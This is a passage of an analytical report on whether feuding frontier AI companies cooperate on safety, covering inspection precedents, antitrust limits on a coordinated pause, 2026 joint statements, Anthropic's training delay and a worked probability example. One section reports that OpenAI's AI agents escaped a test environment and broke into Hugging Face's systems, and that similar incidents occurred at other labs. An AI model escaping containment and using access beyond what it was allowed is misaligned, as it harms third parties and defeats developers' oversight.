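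All of this requires companies or countries to give outsiders access. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whose work Gan discusses, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. AI developers have a similar problem, since an inspector who sees enough of a training run to judge whether it breaks the rules may also see how the company trains its models. OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to welcome an inspector from xAI. Verification can replace much of the trust that companies would otherwise need in each other's promises and statements, but they still have to trust an inspector with their secrets. A neutral inspector could solve this if the companies can agree on one and the inspector's staff do not later join a competitor.

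### Soviet and American inspectors

People often say that enemies can reach agreements if they can check on each other. The best evidence is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, four years after Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

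The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and sites. Inspectors from each country then checked the other's lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first. Inspectors also stayed outside one factory in each country for up to 13 years, examining any vehicle leaving that was large enough to carry a banned missile. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

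The factory inspections are a useful precedent for AI because they limited what inspectors could learn. Inspectors mostly needed to know what left the gate, not how the factory worked. An AI inspector could measure how many chips a data centre has and how much electricity it uses without reading the code.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. This is consistent with inspections having held the agreement together, but it doesn't prove it, since inspectors visiting declared sites could have missed a missile tested elsewhere.

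Being able to check compliance is not enough for enemies to reach an agreement. American and Soviet satellites had been photographing each other's missile bases since the 1960s, long before the two countries agreed to ban any of the missiles. Both also had to prefer a treaty to an arms race. Their agreement was simpler than one on AI would be, because there were only two parties, each could order its own factories to comply, and a missile is a large object that an inspector can recognise. An AI slowdown would have at least five parties, and the difference between a permitted training run and a forbidden one might depend on how the developer uses the same chips.

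### Companies that sued each other and kept trading

Apple and Samsung kept doing business with each other during a bitter legal dispute. Apple sued Samsung in April 2011 for copying the iPhone, and the two fought in courts on four continents. A US jury awarded Apple about $1 billion in 2012, later rulings reduced the sum, and the companies settled in 2018 on undisclosed terms. Samsung supplied parts for the iPhone throughout, including the screen of the iPhone X in 2017.

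Apple needed little trust in Samsung to buy its screens, because it could count them, test them and refuse to pay for bad ones. An agreement between AI developers to slow down would be different, because neither side could verify the other's restraint without a special system of checks. From 2014, Apple also reduced its dependence on Samsung by moving production of its processors to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, though it had commercial reasons to do that anyway. The litigation itself damaged trust over confidential information. Apple had disclosed confidential terms of its licence with Nokia for the case, and when these reached Samsung's staff, a judge made Samsung's lawyers pay some of Apple's and Nokia's costs.

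Apple and Samsung may also be unusual. *Friends and Foes* (Sytch and Tatarynowicz, 2014) studied partnerships and lawsuits among biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies over about a decade. Companies that had sued each other were more likely to do so again and less likely to form a partnership. Companies in a lawsuit may be poor partners for other reasons, such as selling competing drugs, so the study does not prove that lawsuits destroy partnerships. But it suggests that a close alliance between AI developers that have sued each other would be uncommon.

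Competitors can sometimes police each other's safety through an industry body. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and shares good practice, with Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful. One likely reason is that a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose serious penalties, while the chemical companies had no such backing. In the model, a penalty lowers d, so rivals need less trust in each other when an outside authority can punish cheats.

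### Why competition law matters

Even companies that trusted each other completely might not be able to legally agree to slow down. Under the Sherman Act, courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output automatically, as they do price-fixing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause looks like such an agreement, because competitors would be promising to stop developing and releasing products. The Act also makes it risky for rivals to agree not to poach each other's staff.

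A court might instead apply the more lenient rule of reason, but safety could still be a weak defence. In 1978 a professional association defended its ban on engineers competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. Few company lawyers would want to test this in court, since private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

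The risk depends on how the companies organise the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, which stop work on similar models until everyone has dealt with the danger. The table covers three versions and a fourth option in which Congress requires the pause.

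| Design | What each company can rely on | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Only public pressure on its rivals | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | The auditor's tests and the contracts | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits another's output |
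| The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other | Promises, notifications and penalties | High |
| Congress requires companies to pause when a model crosses a set threshold | The law | Largely removed |

Commitments, notifications and penalties for cheating reduce the need for trust and make a pause more likely to last. They also create the legal problem, because they are good evidence that competitors have made an agreement. Companies that want to avoid lawsuits are left with the design that requires the most trust.

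In September 2026, after several chief executives had publicly supported a slowdown, plaintiffs filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs would have to show that an agreement existed, and executives who support the same idea in public have not necessarily made one. But the suit gives companies another reason to be careful about what they say to each other.

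The uncertainty may already affect more ordinary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may discourage companies from sharing unreleased ones. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor, so the law is probably not the only reason.

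### Guidance or an exemption

In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, partly because, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), they dated from 2000 and did not address technologies such as AI. On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, asked for public comments on new guidance, as the Mercatus Center noted. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when a court should apply the rule of reason to a pause.

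Besides seeking guidance, AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase implies that the companies want to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

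The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could protect the leading companies from newcomers and let them spend less on research while charging the same prices. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also want both regulation and an exemption. Regulation would bind rivals that refused to cooperate, and an exemption would allow the others to start before Congress acted.

The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Others suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would suit a detailed slowdown agreement because officials could approve only particular terms. But it would not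 bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so companies would still face some risk.

A narrower exemption is also possible. A March 2026 Lawfare article suggested that Congress could create safe harbours for safety work or copy the antitrust exemption that already covers companies sharing information about cyberattacks. This kind of exemption would make it easier for developers to warn each other about dangerous capabilities, but it would have to be much broader to cover a joint limit on training.

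A law requiring all developers to slow down under the same conditions would avoid most of these problems. Companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other, and they would depend less on their rivals' promises. The law would not bind developers abroad, and an agreement that included them would have to satisfy other countries' competition laws too. The European Union bans anticompetitive agreements under Article 101 of its main treaty, but exempts some that bring enough benefits to consumers. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examined how several forms of cooperation on AI safety might conflict with that article and suggested ways to reduce the risk.

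## What the same companies agreed on while they fought

In mid-July 2026, while OpenAI was asking a court to make xAI pay its legal costs, Altman and Musk both publicly praised a plan for policing their companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote the plan. Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI partly because they feared Google.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's public models. The tests took some staff time and let each company report faults in its competitor's models. Between June and early December 2026, leaders or staff of rival developers took the same public position on safety at least seven more times.

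| Date (2026) | Joint act | Who took part | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A proposal to the G7 governments for common AI standards | AI company executives | Nothing unless governments accept |
| 14 July | Hassabis's plan for a standards body | Google DeepMind, with praise from Altman and Musk | Nothing yet |
| 28 July | The "Pacing the Frontier" letter | More than 1,100 employees, then OpenAI and Anthropic as companies | Nothing yet |
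| 12 September | Amodei's call for slower development | Anthropic, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. Agreeing cost the others little |
| 29 September | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia | Controls and audits, if the companies carry them out |
| 9 November | The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta | Some outside testing and shared alerts about incidents |
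| 5 December | A statement on cryptography | OpenAI and Anthropic | Tighter access to their own findings |

### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

The G7 proposal was the vaguest of these. According to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), the executives asked governments to share oversight with the companies through a common system for setting standards.

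A month later Hassabis offered more detail in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which stockbrokers pay for and which polices them under a federal agency's supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangers such as skill at cyberattacks. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before being sold in the United States.

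Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough. This might ease the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following a supervised regulator rather than a private pact.

Altman called the plan "thoughtful", and Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall", according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Hassabis said the leaders of the other major labs agreed with him at a high level, and he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

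Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared written proposals by three chief executives, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they differed on enforcement. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and would make access to frontier models and markets depend on compliance. A company whose model failed a test in the first year could still release it under Hassabis's plan but not under Amodei's.

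Kahn also describes FINRA's mixed record. In the first year after it gained the power to label risky brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. Far fewer companies would fund an AI body than fund FINRA, so each might have more influence over it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted a clear path from voluntary to mandatory testing.

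### From the July letter to the White House

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published two weeks after Hassabis's essay, makes a single request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed it as companies after it came out, according to Notebookcheck. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

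The number of signers later rose to 1,386. The signers listed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had hired away from OpenAI a year earlier. Sutskever signed too. One of the comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* warned that an international effort had to be done well because "a bad implementation can make things worse".

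The letter does not call on any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one later, with a neutral party checking it. Signing therefore required almost nothing of the companies in July, though it may be awkward for OpenAI or Anthropic to lobby against such tools once they exist.

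On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One of his reasons was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building AI. The other was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Although Amodei had accused OpenAI of "safety theater" six months earlier over its Pentagon contract, he wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

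His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that the evaluators could verify any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He said these agreements would sometimes need government help for legal reasons. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since it could not carry out the others alone.

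*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted on social media on the same day, agreeing that AI development should slow down. Nine days earlier, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI had asked the companies to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that others could verify (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The posts fell well short of such a framework.

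Each of the four also had a selfish reason to like the idea. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and argued that companies openly competing for customers and investors should not police themselves. A leading company may like a slowdown because it would keep its lead, and a trailing company may like one because it could catch up if nobody checked whether it had slowed down too.

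The White House accord on 29 September was the only one of the seven joint acts to include all five main frontier developers. They promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Musk, Brockman, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Pichai attended the meeting, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Brockman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, and Amodei's company had lost in court to the government four days earlier.

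The accord is voluntary, though the administration was considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is harsh but mostly fair, although outside audits would be a real burden if the companies took them seriously.

The commitments in November's Paris Call went little further. The Next Web reported that its signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. They had signed the White House accord alongside the same rivals, so they probably did not stay out because of who else was signing.

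The cryptography statement is the most concrete of the seven. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had helped find weaknesses in cryptography, and the companies had told the government about them. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both to pause such research. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. Each company's caution is only effective if the other is careful too, since Anthropic would achieve nothing by keeping an attack secret if OpenAI's model gave the same attack to a customer.

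### Rivals as customers

Some of the feuding companies also do a lot of business with each other. Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it for customers. In October 2025 Anthropic said it would expand its use of Google's AI chips to as many as one million, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI also began renting computers from Google that year. In May 2026, three months after Musk publicly insulted Anthropic's AI, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that his AI company had built for its own models.

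These deals involve far more money than the joint statements, but they are weaker evidence of a norm. The buyer gets computers and the seller gets paid, so nobody gives anything up for safety. The deals do show that a public insult need not prevent a contract when both sides gain from it and can easily check that the other is doing its part. The Colossus deal also required some trust, since Anthropic would be running confidential work on a competitor's machines. Strengthening OpenAI's main rival may also have suited Musk.

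### What Anthropic's delay cost

Anthropic has made the clearest sacrifice by delaying pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delay on 30 November. It lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, to give Anthropic time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

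Anthropic paused some model launches and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought people were overlooking a larger sacrifice, which was that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

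*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff and models can continue their research during the delay, and the postponed run can use any better methods they find.

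The 14-day wait sounds smaller but has more effect because it applies again to each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is not independent confirmation. They say the effect is modest because researchers would use the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

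Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much less polite. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50.

The commercial cost of the delay is also hard to see. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, which had only recently begun trading, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. A few hours of trading is limited evidence, but investors evidently did not think the company had given up its position. An inexpensive delay can be sincere, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if restraint were expensive.

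By 5 December no rival was known to have matched the delay, although five days is not much time to change a training schedule. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wanted to pace development. Altman had earlier said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and OpenAI also shut down the research model involved. Those steps presumably set OpenAI back too, but they followed an accident in its own systems, so they are better evidence of caution after a scare than of willingness to hold back for the sake of a shared norm.

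Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Rather than rely on his rivals' goodwill, he wants a law that would require every frontier company to assess risks, submit to outside testing, admit evaluators and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic is willing to wait alone. The gap roughly reflects how much he fears that others would carry on, and so how far he is from the trust threshold at which holding back without a guarantee makes sense.

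### Who has sued whom

Five lawsuits between companies have come up in these disputes, and all five are against OpenAI.

| Plaintiff | Suits | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk and his companies | State suit over OpenAI's mission, February 2024 | Musk withdrew it |
| | Federal suit over the same mission, August 2024 | Jury found he sued too late, and he said he would appeal |
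| | Antitrust suit over the iPhone, August 2025 (also against Apple) | Apple settled, and the case against OpenAI was still open |
| | Trade-secret suit, September 2025 | Judge dismissed it, and xAI is appealing |
| Apple | Trade-secret suit, July 2026 | Open |
| OpenAI | None, but two counterclaims against Musk | Open |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta | None | |

The count leaves out xAI's suit against its former engineer Xuechen Li, Anthropic's suits against the government and the subscribers' suit against four developers, because none was filed by one company against another. By this count, Musk's side filed four of the five suits. The first two cover largely the same complaint, so those four could reasonably count as three disputes.

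No lawsuit among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta is publicly known, though they have had plenty of occasions to sue. Meta hired OpenAI's researchers, OpenAI used Claude in ways that Anthropic said broke its terms, and Anthropic mocked OpenAI in a Super Bowl advertisement. The companies responded with memos, advertisements, higher pay and closed accounts. The lawsuits in this report are therefore only weak evidence about frontier developers in general, though they are good evidence about Musk and OpenAI.

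### An example with numbers

The companies may share a norm of cooperation on safety that they would keep even when it put them at a disadvantage. How much all this should change an outsider's mind about that depends on how much more likely the evidence would be with such a norm than without it. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so the ones below are assumptions chosen to show the reasoning.

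| Assumption | If the norm exists | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of hostility like that of 2024 to 2026 | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of joint statements like those of 2026 | 80% | 50% |

Imagine 1,000 industries like this one. The norm exists in 300 of them, and 150 of those are as hostile as the AI industry. Of the 700 without the norm, 630 are as hostile. In total, 780 industries are this hostile and 150 of them have the norm, so seeing the hostility lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance that the norm exists from 30% to 19%.

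The five suits are not independent pieces of evidence. Musk's side filed four of them, partly over the same events, and after he first sued OpenAI, another suit was much less surprising, whether or not other companies respected the norm. Treating the suits as independent would mean multiplying the number of industries with the norm by 50% five times, and the number without it by 90% five times. That would leave about 9 industries with the norm and 413 without it, wrongly lowering the probability to 2%.

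Joint statements, by contrast, are evidence for the norm. Of the 150 hostile industries with the norm, 120 would also produce such statements, as would 315 of the 630 without it, so the probability of the norm rises from 19% to 28%. The statements are not independent either, because many of the same people endorsed much the same idea. Counting five of them separately would raise the probability from 19% to 71%, which is as wrong as the 2% figure.

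The assumption about hostility is probably the most doubtful, given who filed the suits. If a norm among the other companies would have done little to restrain Musk, there might be an 80% chance of hostility like this even with the norm. The 30% estimate would then fall only to 28%, and the joint statements would raise it to 38%.

Acts that require a company to sacrifice something could matter much more. For the probability to rise from 28% to 50%, an outsider would have to see something about 2.6 times as likely with the norm as without it. Anthropic's delay may not be enough, since a leading company that wants to look responsible might delay anyway. If the delay is twice as likely with the norm, the probability rises to 43%. If OpenAI or Google then postponed one of its own training runs, and that were four times as likely with the norm, the probability would reach about 75%.

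### Three readings of the record

Some people think the norm, if it ever existed, is gone. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, came close to saying so after Anthropic called in June for a way to pause AI development worldwide. "Zero chance there will be a slowdown," he said, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed and that Musk would never slow down.

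Much of what has happened since then supports him. For half a year the companies' own leaders said that development was dangerously fast, but the companies produced mostly statements. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, OpenAI signed the next day. The act of restraint that required the largest sacrifice gains a few days, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, and rivals have not yet copied it. But "zero chance" was too strong even in June. Musk has since endorsed a slower pace, though only in words, and Anthropic has slowed down slightly without being forced to.

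Others see the feuds as ordinary business that leaves room for cooperation on safety. Altman and Brockman take roughly this view in an essay that praises competition and proposes shared safety standards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that there were "many bitter rivalries and disagreements in the industry", and that the strong agreement in the July letter despite them was a warning to take seriously.

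This reading explains the timing well. Musk and Altman praised the same plan in the week their lawyers were arguing over legal fees, and nobody is known to have refused to sign anything because of who else was signing. It also explains why rivals rent each other's computers. Its weakness is that the companies have cooperated almost entirely where cooperating required little of them. A company willing to sign a statement with a rival it is suing may still refuse to join that rival in a real slowdown, which would require much more sacrifice and trust.

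A third view is that some of the fighting enforces the norm. Its main advocate is Amodei, who calls the process a "Race to the Top". He says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she rejected that this was why. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies nearly always start to take the practice more seriously. Customers and the press can have the same effect. If he is right, competition for researchers partly serves the purpose of a regulator, without any agreement that could break antitrust law. Musk similarly presents his main lawsuit as holding OpenAI to its founding promises, though none of the remedies he sought would have made OpenAI's models safer.

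Amodei's account is plausible because good researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. But it is his own account, and he gives no example of a practice that a rival adopted for this reason. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it pushes its rivals to develop AI faster as well as more safely. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the strategy works better for the company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

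The ordinary-business reading fits the lawsuits and the hiring best, because they were mostly about money, control and staff. Amodei's reading fits a few of the quarrels between OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the one over advertising in chatbots, where public criticism led Altman to make a specific promise. Anthropic's training delay is a harder test of Amodei's reading, because a rival that copied the delay would lose time as well as make a promise. Amodei himself no longer relies on competition alone, and now wants Congress to require every company to do most of what he once hoped they would copy.
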